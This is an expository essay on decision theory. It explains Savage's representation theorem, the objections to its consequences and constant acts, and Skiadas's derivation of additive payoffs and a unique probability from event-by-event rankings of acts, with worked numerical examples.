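# Recovering Subjective Payoffs from Choices Without Given Consequences

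## Savage's consequences and the reasons for dropping them

Decision theory studies how agents rank their options, particularly when the results depend on facts the agent does not know. On the standard account, a rational agent assigns a probability to each way the world might be and a number, the utility, to each thing that might happen to them, and prefers the option with the highest average utility. Nobody can observe these numbers directly, but an observer can see, or at least ask, which of two options the agent prefers. Decision theorists have therefore proved theorems that derive the numbers from preferences. The American statistician Leonard Savage published the best known of these in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). His theorem starts from a complete list of what could happen to the agent. A smaller family of theorems does without the list and derives from preferences alone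 how much each option is worth in each circumstance.

### States, acts and consequences

Savage introduced his vocabulary with an example about an omelet, which Gaifman and Liu (2015) retell in *Context-Dependent Utilities*. John's wife has broken five good eggs into a bowl. John, who has to finish the omelet, finds a sixth egg that may be rotten. He can break it into the bowl with the others, break it into a saucer to inspect it, or throw it away.

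| Act | The sixth egg is good | The sixth egg is rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | six-egg omelet | no omelet, five good eggs ruined |
| Break it into a saucer | six-egg omelet, a saucer to wash | five-egg omelet, a saucer to wash |
| Throw it away | five-egg omelet, a good egg wasted | five-egg omelet |

Each column of the table is a state, a full description of how the uncertain world might be, and an event is a set of states. Each row is an act, and each cell holds a consequence, which is what happens to John if he chooses that act and that state is the true one. Savage specifies the consequences before he asks for any preference, so he can define an act mathematically as a function that assigns a consequence to every state.

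John can do only three things, but Savage asks for preferences over far more. Two states and six different consequences allow 36 functions from states to consequences, and John has to rank them all, because a ranking of three acts is compatible with countless combinations of probabilities and utilities. Savage proved that if an agent's ranking of all such acts obeys his axioms, there are a probability p and a utility u for which the agent ranks act f at least as high as act g exactly when

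Σ p(s)u(f(s)) ≥ Σ p(s)u(g(s)),

where the sum runs over the states s. (Savage's own axioms force the number of states to be infinite, and an integral then replaces the sum.) Decision theorists call a result of this form a representation theorem. It does not establish that John multiplies anything in his head. It establishes that someone who knew p and u could reproduce every one of his preferences by calculation.

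The second half of the theorem says that the probability is unique and that the utility is unique up to a positive affine transformation, which means u can be replaced by ku + b for any k above 0. Temperature scales have the same freedom, since Celsius and Fahrenheit differ only in their zero and their unit. Suppose John's utilities are 10 for the six-egg omelet, 9 for the same omelet with a saucer to wash, 8 for a plain five-egg omelet, 7 for a five-egg omelet with either a saucer to wash or a good egg wasted, and 0 for the ruined bowl. If he is 90 per cent sure that the egg is good, the three acts average 9, 8.8 and 7.1, so he breaks it into the bowl. Doubling every utility and adding 5 changes the averages to 23, 22.6 and 19.2 but keeps them in the same order.

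Savage derives both probability and utility from bets. Fix one good consequence and one bad one, and let a bet on an event yield the good consequence if the event occurs and the bad one otherwise. The agent's preferences between these bets rank events by likelihood, and when the events are divisible finely enough, only one assignment of probabilities fits the ranking. Utility is measured on a scale where the constant act that yields the bad consequence in every state has 0 and the one that yields the good consequence in every state has 1. If an act lies between these two in the agent's preferences, its utility can be the probability of an event such that the agent is indifferent between the act and a bet on that event.

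### The axioms that make the bets readable

Savage's most famous axiom is the sure-thing principle, under which a ranking of two acts depends only on the states in which they differ. Pawitan and Lee (2021), in *On rereading Savage*, illustrate it with a race between horses A, B and C. One ticket pays $100 if A wins, and another pays the same if B wins. Anyone who prefers the first ticket must also prefer it after both tickets gain a payment of $100 if C wins, since the two still pay the same in that case. Savage's illustration was a businessman who would buy a property if he knew the Republicans would win the next election, and also if he knew the Democrats would, and so buys it. Pawitan and Lee fairly object that this example involves only two acts, while the principle relates four, and that it better fits the simpler rule of dominance.

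The sure-thing principle allows Savage to define preference given an event in terms of preferences between whole acts. An agent prefers f to g given an event E if she prefers f to g after both acts are altered outside E so that they agree there. The principle guarantees that it makes no difference how they are altered, as long as they agree outside E.

Two further axioms separate tastes from beliefs. Under Savage's third axiom, an agent who prefers one consequence to another outright also prefers it given any non-null event, so learning more about the state never reverses a taste. An event is null if the agent is indifferent between all acts given that event. Under the fourth axiom, which of two events an agent would rather bet on does not depend on the prize. If John would rather bet on rain than on snow to win $100, he would also rather bet on rain to win a bottle of wine. Without these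 axioms, a bet on rain could reflect either a liking for money in the rain or a belief that rain is coming.

### Constant acts

The bets need acts that yield the same consequence in every state. When he derives utilities later in his proof, Savage tacitly assumes that every consequence has such an act. Gaifman and Liu call this assumption miraculous. One of the 36 functions in John's problem yields a six-egg omelet in both columns, so John has to rank an act that would make a good six-egg omelet out of five good eggs and a rotten one. Gaifman and Liu credit Peter Fishburn, a decision theorist who analysed Savage's proof in 1970, with the general point that the consequences possible in one state may have nothing in common with those possible in another.

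Savage's second example has the same problem. Jane is going on a picnic and can afford either a bathing suit or a tennis racquet, but she doesn't know whether her friends will choose a place near water. Although she could own a racquet in any state, Savage did not count owning one as a consequence, because whether she would rather own the racquet or the suit depends on where the picnic is. His consequences were instead things like a refreshing swim with friends, or sitting on a hot beach with a new racquet while the friends swim. A constant act would then have to give Jane the swim even in the state where she sits on the beach without a suit.

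The mathematician Robert Aumann put a harder case to Savage in *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971*, published in 1987 as an appendix to an essay by the economist Jacques Drèze. Aumann sketched the case, and *Do bets reveal beliefs?* (Baccelli, 2015) works it out in detail. Mr. Smith's wife is about to undergo an operation that will either cure her or kill her, and an observer wants to learn from his bets how likely he thinks she is to survive. The natural consequences are sums of money. Mr. Smith can receive the same sum in both states, so the constant acts exist, but he may value it differently depending on whether his wife survives.

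In one of Baccelli's versions, Mr. Smith thinks his wife is as likely to live as to die. If she lives, his utility for money equals the sum in dollars. If she dies, he becomes cautious, and his utility is the square root of the sum. He can choose between two bets that pay $100, one on her death and one on an event of probability one tenth that can occur only if she lives. The bet on her death is worth half of √100, or 5, and the other is worth a tenth of 100, or 10, so he prefers the second bet. If the prize is $9 instead, the values are 1.5 and 0.9, and he prefers the bet on her death. This violates Savage's fourth axiom, so the bets do not rank the two events consistently. In another version, Mr. Smith would become ascetic from grief if his wife died and would prefer less money to more. This violates the third axiom, and an observer who inferred his beliefs from his bets would conclude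 that he thinks his wife's death less likely than an impossible event.

According to Baccelli, Savage replied that the observer had described the consequences in too little detail. Mr. Smith cares about "$50 and she has died" or "$50 and she has lived", not "$50" alone. But the constant act for "$50 and she has lived" must then deliver that consequence even in the state in which she died. With two sums of money and two outcomes of the operation, there are now four consequences and 16 acts. Only four of those acts are possible, and none of the four is constant. So Savage's axioms fail in Aumann's case if the consequences are only sums of money, and adding her survival or death to them makes the constant acts impossible.

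Part of this objection can be answered. Replacing each consequence with an equivalent sum of money would supply the missing constant acts, but Gaifman and Liu point out that this gives up the chief attraction of Savage's system, its ability to evaluate things other than money. They offer a better solution by proving a version of the theorem, for acts with finitely many possible consequences, that needs only two constant acts. The miraculous omelet is then unnecessary. But the two constant acts must still serve as fixed points of measurement in every state, which raises a separate difficulty even if both acts are possible.

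### A convention that no choice can test

A constant act, such as receiving $100 whatever happens, has the same consequence in every state. Savage's representation also gives it the same utility in every state. In *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making*, the economist Edi Karni (2008) argues that this is a convention that choices can neither confirm nor refute. The axioms do not imply it. If one divides the utilities in each state by a positive number, multiplies that state's probability by the same number, and rescales the probabilities to sum to one, every preference stays the same. Savage's probability is unique only among representations that obey the convention.

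In another of Baccelli's versions, Mr. Smith again gives his wife an even chance of surviving the operation. If she died he would carry on, but each dollar would be worth half as much to him. A bet that pays a dollar if she survives is therefore worth 0.5 to him, and one that pays a dollar if she dies is worth 0.25. An observer who assumes that a dollar is worth the same in both states will attribute this two-to-one ratio entirely to belief, and wrongly conclude that Mr. Smith gives her two chances in three. Checking Savage's axioms would not reveal the error, because his preferences satisfy all of them. Offering him more bets on the operation would not reveal it either, because a man who really believed she had two chances in three, and valued a dollar equally in both states, would make the same choices.

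Savage's representation can also assign probability zero to an event that the agent thinks possible. If nothing would matter to Mr. Smith after his wife's death, he is indifferent between all bets on it, so the representation gives it probability zero, whatever he believes. In *Expected Utility in 3D* (2021), Baccelli concludes more generally that preferences satisfying Savage's axioms are compatible with any probability that gives positive probability to every state the agent's choices reveal to matter. One could attribute the same uniform probability to every agent who obeys the axioms and explain all the differences in their behavior by utility.

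One defence of the convention is that an observer who wants only to predict which bets Mr. Smith will take loses nothing by it, because every admissible representation yields the same predictions. Baccelli grants this but replies that it does not help someone who wants to know Mr. Smith's beliefs, such as Mrs. Smith, who might base her decision about the operation on her husband's expert opinion. Karni adds a case in which the convention can also lead to wrong predictions. An insurer whose client can influence the risk may describe the client's present preferences correctly with the wrong probabilities and utilities, and then mispredict those preferences once new information comes in. The insurer may also offer a policy that the client accepts but that gives the client the wrong incentives. The defence therefore covers only a fixed set of choices at a fixed time, and it does not help anyone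 who wants to know how much an outcome is worth in one state compared with another.

### What the observer cannot list

Savage's order of work is also open to question, because the observer has to list the consequences before seeing any preferences. An observer can do this easily for eggs, but less easily when the agent cares about a feeling, or a relation to another person, that an outsider cannot see. For example, an observer could not tell from the sums of money on offer whether Mr. Smith would become cautious, ascetic or indifferent as a widower.

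*Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?* (Baccelli and Mongin, 2021) discusses two examples from the economist Amartya Sen in which the trouble arises without any uncertainty about states. In the first, a guest offered three pieces of cake takes the middle-sized one, but takes the smallest when offered only the smaller two. If the consequences are pieces of cake, the guest is inconsistent, because a piece chosen from three should still be chosen when one of the others is removed. But the guest is being polite by never taking the largest piece on the plate. In the second example, someone accepts an invitation to tea at an acquaintance's house, then declines it on hearing that cocaine is also on offer. The tea is the same, but the offer of cocaine has changed the guest's opinion of the host.

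In both cases, an observer who knows the agent's motive can easily understand the choices and write the motive into the consequences. But the observer usually learns the motive from the puzzling choice or by asking. Agents who feel regret or disappointment also care about what might have happened instead, which a list of cakes or dollars would leave out.

### Redescription and its price

Savage's general reply is the same as his reply about Mr. Smith, that the modeller should describe consequences in enough detail to include everything the agent cares about. This reply has considerable merit, since his axioms do not dictate how finely to describe a consequence, and a bad description is the modeller's fault. Wolfgang Schwarz, a philosopher who has answered Baccelli and Mongin, is inclined to agree; he would keep the simple expected utility rule and put the constraints on the utility function.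 He also notes that people use "expected utility theory" for two different projects, one in which utility attaches only to material goods and one in which it may attach to anything that matters to the agent. Much of the disagreement over redescription comes from confusing the two.

Writing the state into every consequence still has serious drawbacks. Savage put forward his third and fourth axioms as conditions that an agent's preferences might fail to meet, and Baccelli objects that under this approach no dependence of tastes on the state can violate them. Insurance economists routinely assume that the value of money to people depends on their health, and the approach would rule out that assumption by definition. Baccelli and Mongin make a similar objection about Sen's cakes. Once the options are described as "the second-largest of three" and "the smaller of two", the two plates have no option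 in common, so the guest satisfies the consistency condition only because it no longer applies to anything. According to the encyclopedia entry *Savage, Leonard James*, Savage had also hoped to work with summary "small worlds" instead of "grand worlds" complete in every detail, but including everything that matters in a consequence brings the model much closer to a grand world.

Redescription does not answer Karni's argument either. If each consequence includes the state, separating belief from utility requires comparing impossible acts, such as one that gives Mr. Smith $50 and a living wife in the state in which she has died. He may have an opinion about such acts, but nobody can observe him choosing one.

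The policy also makes the list of consequences nearly redundant when it is applied fully. If the consequence of an act in a state has to mention the state, the act, the options the agent passed over and the agent's feelings about them, then no two cells of the table need share a consequence, and each entry is just a longer name for its row and column. The alternative is to treat acts as unanalysed objects and ask the agent to rank act-event pairs, comparing act x on the supposition that event F holds with act y on the supposition that event G holds. One can derive a subjective payoff u(x, s) for each act x in each state s from such rankings, without first specifying what the act would bring about.

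## Ranking acts event by event and deriving additive payoffs

The economist Costis Skiadas (1997) built a general theory of this kind in *Conditioning and Aggregation of Preferences*. It starts from a set of states, a set of acts and, for every event, one ranking of the acts. An act is only a name, such as "take the bus", and not a function from states to consequences as in Savage's theory. Skiadas wanted to cover consequences that are subjective or hard to define, so he left consequences out of the formal theory and let them affect it only through the rankings.

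An example with two events and two acts illustrates most of the steps. Ruth is deciding whether to visit a museum (act a) or go for a hike (act b) on Saturday. She thinks the probability of rain is 0.25. The museum is worth 8 to her if it rains and 4 if it's dry, while the hike is worth 0 if it rains and 8 if it's dry. On average, the museum is worth 0.25 × 8 + 0.75 × 4 = 5 and the hike 0.75 × 8 = 6. An observer knows none of these numbers, only that Ruth ranks the museum above the hike given rain, but the hike above the museum given dry weather and overall. The theorem concerns how many of the numbers the observer could recover if Ruth ranked many more acts in the same way.

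### What it means to rank acts on an event

Ruth makes all three judgements on Friday, so her ranking given rain is an advance view of what the museum and the hike would each bring her if it rained. Skiadas (1998) restates the framework in *Recursive utility and preferences for information* and explains that ranking x at least as high as y on F means regarding the overall consequences of x on F as at least as desirable as those of y. He uses "consequences" informally. Nobody has to list them, and they can include the agent's state of mind.

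This is different from what Ruth would choose after learning that it will rain. Suppose a patient is deciding whether to take a test for an illness that she probably does not have. Her ranking on the event "I am healthy" is the one she makes before she knows whether she is healthy. The test may look attractive then, because it would bring relief. If she already knew she was healthy, it would bring no relief and would take up her morning.

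Unlike Savage's acts, Skiadas's acts have no parts that one could alter outside an event, so he takes the rankings for all events as given. As a result, an observer can learn only Ruth's overall ranking from her choice on Friday and has to ask her for the other two.

### From coherence to an aggregator

The main axiom is coherence. If an agent ranks x at least as high as y on each of two disjoint events F and G, she also ranks x at least as high as y on their union, and strictly higher if she ranks x strictly higher on at least one of the two events. Savage's businessman, who buys the property because he would buy it whichever party won, follows this rule.

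Skiadas calls this condition strict coherence. His condition named coherence is weaker, since it guarantees a strict ranking on the union only if the agent ranks x strictly higher on both events. An agent who judges every act by its worst case satisfies the weaker condition but can violate the stronger one. If two acts are equally disastrous in the rain, she is indifferent between them overall, even if one is much better on a dry day.

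We can turn the rankings into numbers by assigning each act x and event F a number V(x, F) that is higher the higher x ranks on F. This is always possible if there are finitely many acts, and a mild technical condition makes it possible for infinitely many. At this stage, only the order of the numbers within each event is meaningful. Cubing every number for rain and leaving the numbers for dry weather unchanged would describe Ruth's rankings just as well.

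Now suppose that two acts x and y have the same number on F and also the same number on G. The agent is indifferent between them on each event, so coherence makes her indifferent between them on the union, and they have the same number there too. The number of an act on the union therefore depends only on its numbers on the parts. In other words, there is a function A for which

V(x, F or G) = A(V(x, F), V(x, G)).

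Skiadas calls such a function an aggregator. The strict half of coherence makes A rise whenever one argument rises and the other stays the same. Conversely, rankings that come from an aggregator with this property are coherent.

Skiadas has to prove more in his 1998 paper, because he wants one aggregator for each event that works however the event is divided into parts. Two acts may have the same numbers throughout F even though one was evaluated on a coarse division of F and the other on a fine one, and the aggregator must then treat them alike. He therefore compares every act with a common list of reference acts, z₁, z₂, z₃ and so on, each of which gives the same consumption in every state. The nth digit of x on F is 2 if the agent ranks x above zₙ on F, 1 if she is indifferent between them, and 0 if she ranks x below zₙ. He reads the digits as a fraction in base three, so if x ranks above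 z₁ and equal to z₂, its number begins 2/3 + 1/9. If two acts have the same digits throughout F, they compare in the same way with every reference act on the parts of F, and coherence extends this agreement to F itself. The proof uses neither probabilities nor addition, but it assumes that the agent ranks the reference acts in the same order on every event. This assumption resembles Savage's third axiom but applies only to the reference acts, and the simpler argument for two events does not need it.

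Coherence alone is weaker than the sure-thing principle. The principle follows from coherence if acts are again functions from states to consequences and the agent also satisfies a condition Skiadas calls the irrelevance of unrealized alternatives: she is indifferent on F between any two acts that are identical on F. The earlier racing tickets on horses A and B are identical if horse C wins, so the agent is indifferent between them on that event, and by coherence her overall ranking of the tickets must match her ranking on the event "A or B wins". Adding $100 to both tickets if C wins changes neither ticket on "A or B wins" and leaves them identical if C wins, so her overall ranking stays the same. Without the extra condition, what an act brings on F may depend on what it would have brought outside F. Grant, Kajii and Polak caution in *On the Skiadas 'Conditional Preference Approach' to Choice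 Under Uncertainty* that coherence then has less in common with similar conditions on Savage's preferences than it first appears.

Coherence is also hard to defend if the agent's act influences which event occurs. Suppose a student's payoff is 10 from passing an exam and 0 from failing, and studying lowers it by 1. Whether she passes or fails, she would rather not have studied, because 10 is more than 9 and 0 is more than −1. But if studying raises her chance of passing from 0.2 to 0.8, her expected payoff is 0.8 × 9 − 0.2 × 1 = 7 if she studies and only 2 if she doesn't. She is right to study, although coherence requires her to rank not studying higher. The usual remedy is to choose states that she cannot influence, such as "she will pass only if she studies". Ruth's case doesn't have this problem, because neither the museum nor the hike affects the weather.

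### How conjoint measurement turns the aggregator into a sum

An increasing aggregator does not yet measure how much better one act is than another. In the first version of his paper, Skiadas (1991) gave sufficient conditions for the aggregator to be a sum, based on the standard theory of additive conjoint measurement. The economist Gérard Debreu published an early result in that theory in 1960, and the psychologist Duncan Luce and the statistician John Tukey followed in 1964.

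Conjoint measurement derives scales for two or more factors from only a ranking of their combinations. For example, a tenant cares about the rent of a flat and the length of her commute. She is indifferent between paying £900 with a 40-minute commute and paying £1,000 with a 30-minute commute. She is also indifferent between £1,000 with 40 minutes and £1,080 with 30 minutes. In each case the same 10-minute saving exactly makes up for the higher rent, so the rise from £900 to £1,000 and the rise from £1,000 to £1,080 are equally bad for her. Further comparisons of this kind produce a series of equal steps, which form a scale for how much she minds the rent.

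In Skiadas's theory, the factors are events. An act has one place in the ranking for rain and another in the ranking for dry weather, just as a flat has a rent and a commute. Ruth's overall ranking orders these pairs of places.

The observer can use this to compare the museum's advantage in the rain with the hike's advantage on a dry day. Let c be an act that is exactly as good as the hike in the rain and exactly as good as the museum overall. In the rain, c is worse than the museum by the same amount as the hike is, so on a dry day it must be better than the museum by that amount. Ruth ranks the hike above c on a dry day, so the hike's advantage over the museum on a dry day is larger than the museum's advantage over the hike in the rain.

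To find out how much larger, the observer looks for an act that lies halfway between the hike and the museum in the rain. An act is halfway if the same improvement on a dry day makes up for either replacing the museum with that act in the rain or replacing that act with the hike in the rain. The museum is then two half-steps above the hike in the rain. On a dry day, three improvements of the same size lead from the museum up to the hike. The ratio of the museum's advantage in the rain to the hike's advantage on a dry day is therefore 2 to 3. The observer has learned this without knowing anything about Ruth's probabilities.

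The method works only if different series of steps never give contradictory results, and with two events coherence does not guarantee that. Suppose an agent values an act (r, d), with level r in the rain and level d on a dry day, at r + d + min(r, d), so that she gives extra weight to the worse level. She is coherent, since the value rises with either level. She is indifferent between (1, 4) and (2, 2), both worth 6, and between (2, 6) and (3, 4), both worth 10. If her ranking came from adding a score for rain to a score for dry weather, each indifference would give an equation between sums of scores. Adding the two equations and cancelling the scores that appear on both sides would make (1, 6) exactly as good as (3, 2). But she values (1, 6) at 8 and (3, 2) at 7, so no additive scores fit her ranking.

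She violates the Thomsen condition. Let r₁, r₂ and r₃ be levels in the rain and d₁, d₂ and d₃ levels on a dry day. Under this condition, if an agent is indifferent between (r₁, d₂) and (r₂, d₁), and between (r₂, d₃) and (r₃, d₂), she must also be indifferent between (r₁, d₃) and (r₃, d₁). Every additive ranking satisfies the condition, so it has to be an axiom when there are only two events.

With three events, it follows from coherence. Suppose that Ruth distinguishes calm dry weather from windy dry weather and ranks acts on rain, on calm, on wind and on every combination of them. If two acts are equally good on one of the three events, then by coherence her overall ranking of them matches her ranking on the other two events together. Her overall ranking therefore doesn't depend on how good the acts are on the event where they tie. Measurement theorists call this property independence. It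 implies that if two acts are equally good overall and share a level on one event, they remain equally good overall when that level is replaced with any other shared level.

Let d now stand for levels in calm weather, and suppose that the two indifferences in the Thomsen condition hold when both acts have level k in the wind. Choose a level k′ in the wind for which (r₁, d₂, k) is exactly as good as (r₂, d₂, k′), so that the change in the wind makes up for the change in the rain. Then:

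- (r₁, d₃, k) is as good as (r₂, d₃, k′), because one can replace the shared level d₂ with d₃.
- (r₂, d₃, k′) is as good as (r₃, d₂, k′), because one can replace the shared k in the second indifference with k′.
- (r₃, d₂, k′) is as good as (r₃, d₁, k). The first indifference and the choice of k′ make (r₂, d₂, k′) as good as (r₂, d₁, k), and one can replace the shared r₂ with r₃.

Together, these make (r₁, d₃, k) as good as (r₃, d₁, k), as the Thomsen condition requires. The agent who gave extra weight to the worse of two levels could not coherently extend her ranking to a third event in which acts varied just as freely.

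Equal steps of any size now give consistent results, and by making the steps smaller one can assign each act a number in each state. The sum of these numbers over all states represents the overall ranking. The sum over the states in F also represents the ranking for F. To see this, compare x with an act z that is as good as y in every state in F and as good as x in every other state. By coherence, Ruth ranks x above y on F exactly when she ranks x above z overall, and the totals for x and z differ only by what they have in F. So for all disjoint events F and G,

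V(x, F or G) = V(x, F) + V(x, G).

### Which axioms do the work

For finitely many states, the standard conditions of conjoint measurement lead to this result as follows.

| Condition | What it requires | Where the proof uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordering | On each event, the agent can compare any two acts, and her comparisons are transitive | Giving acts numbers on each event |
| Coherence | A ranking that holds on two disjoint events holds on their union | Building the aggregator and establishing independence |
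| Three events that matter | On each of at least three disjoint events, the agent is not indifferent between all acts | Deriving the Thomsen condition |
| Rich acts | For any choice of one act per state, some act is as good as each of them in its state | Finding acts such as c, the halfway act and the level k′ |
| Continuity | No advantage is infinitely larger than another, and levels have no gaps | Measuring every advantage by a real number |

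Only ordering and coherence restrict how a rational agent may judge. Both are necessary, since any agent whose numbers add up in this way satisfies them. Continuity is a technical condition that no finite number of comparisons could refute. The condition on three events holds in most realistic problems, and where it fails, the Thomsen condition can replace it. Skiadas notes that axiomatizations of additive aggregation based on connectedness (the absence of gaps) and continuity, including his own from 1997, assume a rich set of acts.

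The richness condition is the one most open to the objections against Savage, because it requires Ruth to rank many more acts than going to a museum and going on a hike. If she ranked only those two, the observer would learn only that the hike's advantage on a dry day exceeds the museum's advantage in the rain. The ratio of the museum's advantage to the hike's could be 2 to 3 or 2 to 300.

But the condition is easier to meet than Savage's. Ruth needs an act that is as good as the museum in the rain and as good as the hike on a dry day, which might be a trip to a village with good footpaths and a gallery. The trip does not have to bring about the same consequences as either act, and no act has to be equally good in every state. In the case of Mr. Smith and his wife's operation, he compares what an act brings if she dies only with what other acts bring if she dies, so he never has to rank the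 impossible acts that Savage needed.

Richness also fails if an event allows only a few separate levels. For example, if the shops are shut, Ruth's acts may leave her only with dinner or without it. Standard theories require solvability for every factor, meaning roughly that one can always adjust that factor to make up for a change elsewhere. In *Additive Utility Without Restricted Solvability on Every Components*, the computer scientist Christophe Gonzales proves that additive numbers can exist when a restricted form of solvability holds for only two factors, although the numbers are then less precise than in the classical theory. For instance, if no change in the other events could make up for going without dinner, comparisons would show only that the loss exceeds a certain size. Independence also stops being a substitute for the Thomsen condition in such cases, as Gonzales shows with an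 example in which only two factors are solvable.

### What a sum over events permits

Adding over events restricts taste less than it may seem to, because the number for a state can depend on everything the act brings in that state. Skiadas retells an example that the economists Darrell Duffie and Larry Epstein use against theories that add over time as well as over states. In lottery A, someone tosses a coin every day for ten years and pays $100 after each head and nothing after each tail. In lottery B, a single toss decides whether all the payments are $100 or all are zero. Most people find A less risky. But if utility is a sum over both days and states, the lotteries are equally good, because each day offers the same even chance of $100.

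The agent can prefer A if her payoffs are summed only over states. For example, suppose the lotteries are shortened to two days and her payoff in each state is the square root of the total she receives. Lottery A yields $200 with probability 1/4, $100 with probability 1/2 and nothing otherwise, so its average payoff is about 8.5. Lottery B yields $200 or nothing with equal probability, so its average payoff is about 7.1.

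Skiadas also describes a lottery C, which is the same as A except that someone tosses all the coins today. A and C pay the same amounts on the same days in every state, so they are the same act if acts are functions from states to payments. Yet many people would care whether they learned the results all at once or day by day. Skiadas can treat A and C as different acts and assign them different numbers. His 1998 paper does so by pairing each consumption plan with a description of what the agent will know at each time.

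### A common unit and separate zeros

The numbers for Ruth's two acts could be V(a, rain) = 2 and V(a, dry) = 3 for the museum, and V(b, rain) = 0 and V(b, dry) = 6 for the hike. The totals are 5 and 6, which matches her overall ranking, and the advantages stand in the right ratio of 2 to 3. These are not the only numbers that fit. By the uniqueness result of conjoint measurement, one can replace V with any V′ of the form

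V′(x, F) = kV(x, F) + c(F),

where k is a positive number and c(F) is a constant that depends on the event but not on the act. The constants have to add up in the same way as V, so the constant for "rain or dry" is the sum of the constants for rain and for dry.

Every event must have the same k. Doubling the numbers for rain but not those for dry weather would give the museum a total of 7 and the hike 6, reversing their ranking. The zero point, however, can be chosen separately for each event. Adding 10 to both numbers for rain and subtracting 3 from both numbers for dry weather gives the museum 12 for rain and 0 for dry weather, and the hike 10 and 3. The totals are now 12 and 13, so the hike still leads by 1.

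The rankings therefore determine the ratio between any two advantages, even if one is in the rain and the other on a dry day, but not whether an act does better in the rain than on a dry day. For example, the museum's number is lower for rain than for dry weather on the original scale (2 against 3) but higher on the new one (12 against 0). Savage avoided this by giving each constant act the same utility in every state, which supplied a common zero as well as a common unit.

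### Why the numbers do not separate probability from payoff

The museum's numbers, 2 and 3, are weighted payoffs rather than ordinary ones. Each is the product p(s)u(x, s) of a state's probability and the act's payoff in that state. Ruth's probability of rain is 0.25 and the museum's payoff in rain is 8, so its weighted payoff in rain is 2. If it doesn't rain, the weighted payoff is 0.75 times 4, or 3. For the hike, the products are 0.25 times 0, or 0, and 0.75 times 8, or 6. An observer who knows only these products can divide them by any positive probabilities for the states to get payoffs that fit.

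| Probability of rain | Museum's payoffs (rain, dry) | Hike's payoffs (rain, dry) | Museum's weighted payoffs | Hike's weighted payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 8, 4 | 0, 8 | 2, 3 | 0, 6 |
| 0.5 | 4, 6 | 0, 12 | 2, 3 | 0, 6 |
| 0.8 | 2.5, 15 | 0, 30 | 2, 3 | 0, 6 |

The person in the top row doubts that it will rain and would get a good deal out of the museum if it did. The person in the bottom row expects rain but has much more at stake on a dry day. Both rank the acts the same way on every event, so no ranking of the kind described so far can distinguish them. This is the same trade-off that Karni found behind Savage's convention, but Skiadas's theory has no constant acts on which to base a convention. The rankings require only that a state have positive probability if the agent prefers some acts to others there.

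Comparing averages instead of totals does not help. Let U(x, F) be the average payoff of x over F, which is V(x, F) divided by the probability of F. When Ruth compares two acts on the same event, both totals are divided by the same probability, so the ranking is the same whatever that probability is. For example, if the museum's average payoff in the rain is 8 when rain has probability 0.25, it is 4 when rain has probability 0.5. The hike's average is 0 in both cases, so the museum still ranks higher.

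The probability matters when we compare payoffs across events. With the payoffs in the top row, the museum is better for Ruth in the rain than on a dry day (8 against 4), but with those in the middle row it is worse (4 against 6). The additive theorem uses no cross-event comparisons, such as a ranking of (museum, rain) against (museum, dry). Skiadas (1997) obtains a unique probability in *Subjective Probability under Additive Aggregation of Conditional Preferences*, still without taking consequences as given.

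## How comparisons between different events fix the probability

Suppose Ruth can also say whether she would find a Saturday at the museum better if it rained or if it stayed dry. She is now ranking the pair (museum, rain) against the pair (museum, dry), and she could also rank (museum, rain) against (hike, dry). If she can do this for all acts and events, the act-event pairs form a single ranking, and an observer can give each pair a number U(x, F), with higher numbers for higher-ranked pairs. A pair rated 8 in the rain then ranks equally with a pair rated 8 on a dry day. The numbers V(x, F) did not allow this comparison because they came from separate rankings within each event.

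### Averages instead of sums

The numbers V add up over events, but payoffs on a common scale should average. For disjoint events F and G, the target is

U(x, F or G) = wU(x, F) + (1 − w)U(x, G),

where w is the probability of F given that one of the two events occurs. The weight can differ between pairs of events, but it has to be the same for every act. Solving for it gives

w = [U(x, F or G) − U(x, G)] / [U(x, F) − U(x, G)],

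provided that x is not equally good on both events.

Ruth's museum is worth 8 in the rain, 4 on a dry day and 5 overall, so her probability of rain is (5 − 4)/(8 − 4) = 0.25. Her hike is worth 0 in the rain, 8 on a dry day and 6 overall, which also gives (6 − 8)/(0 − 8) = 0.25. For both acts, the overall payoff lies a quarter of the way from the dry-day payoff to the rain payoff. Changing the zero and unit of the payoff scale doesn't affect the probability, as long as the change is the same for every event. If we double all the payoffs and add 5, the museum's calculation becomes (15 − 13)/(21 − 13), which is still 0.25.

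The same calculation works inside an event. Suppose the hike is worth 10 to Ruth in calm dry weather and 4 in windy dry weather. Since it is worth 8 to her in dry weather overall, her probability of calm given dry weather is (8 − 4)/(10 − 4), or two thirds. Multiplying this by 0.75, her probability of dry weather, gives a probability of 0.5 for calm dry weather and leaves 0.25 for windy dry weather. The hike's average value over rain, calm dry weather and windy dry weather is then 0.25 × 0 + 0.5 × 10 + 0.25 × 4 = 6, the same as before.

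In his paper on subjective probability, Skiadas proves that, given certain assumptions, for any set of mutually exclusive scenarios that covers all the possibilities, the utility of an act is the expected value of its conditional utilities in those scenarios under a unique probability. He takes neither probabilities nor consequences as given. As in his additive theory, an act's conditional utility can depend on the state and on what the act would have brought in other states. Savage's formula follows as a special case if acts assign given consequences to states, the value of an act on an event depends only on what it yields there (separability), and the same consequence is equally good in every state.

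### Two matches between events

Rankings within events cannot determine a probability by themselves. Ruth's rankings, for example, fitted 0.25, 0.5 and 0.8 equally well. Any proof of uniqueness must also connect the scale for rain to the scale for dry weather, though a very limited connection is enough.

In the rival description of Ruth, rain has probability 0.5, the museum is worth 4 in the rain and 6 on a dry day, and the hike is worth 0 and 12. This description is wrong because Ruth ranks (museum, rain) above (museum, dry). But adding 5 to both payoffs in the rain corrects the ranking without changing the probability. The museum is now worth 9 in the rain and 6 on a dry day. All her rankings within events stay the same, and the hike still beats the museum overall, by 8.5 to 7.5. One comparison between events therefore rules out the original payoffs but not the probability.

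Ruth also finds the museum in the rain exactly as good as the hike on a dry day. To match this, we have to add 8 instead of 5 to the rain payoffs in the rival description, which makes the museum worth 12 and the hike 8 in the rain. The hike in the rain is then worth more than the museum on a dry day, 8 against 6. But Ruth prefers the museum on a dry day to the hike in the rain, so no choice of zeros makes a probability of 0.5 fit her rankings.

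Her answers rule out any probability of rain of 0.4 or more. The better act in the rain is as good as the better act on a dry day, but the worse act in the rain is worse than the worse act on a dry day, so the gap between the acts is wider in the rain. The rankings within events showed that, after weighting by probability, the gap in the rain is two thirds of the gap on a dry day. Since the unweighted gap is wider in the rain, rain must be less than two thirds as likely as dry weather, which puts its probability below 0.4.

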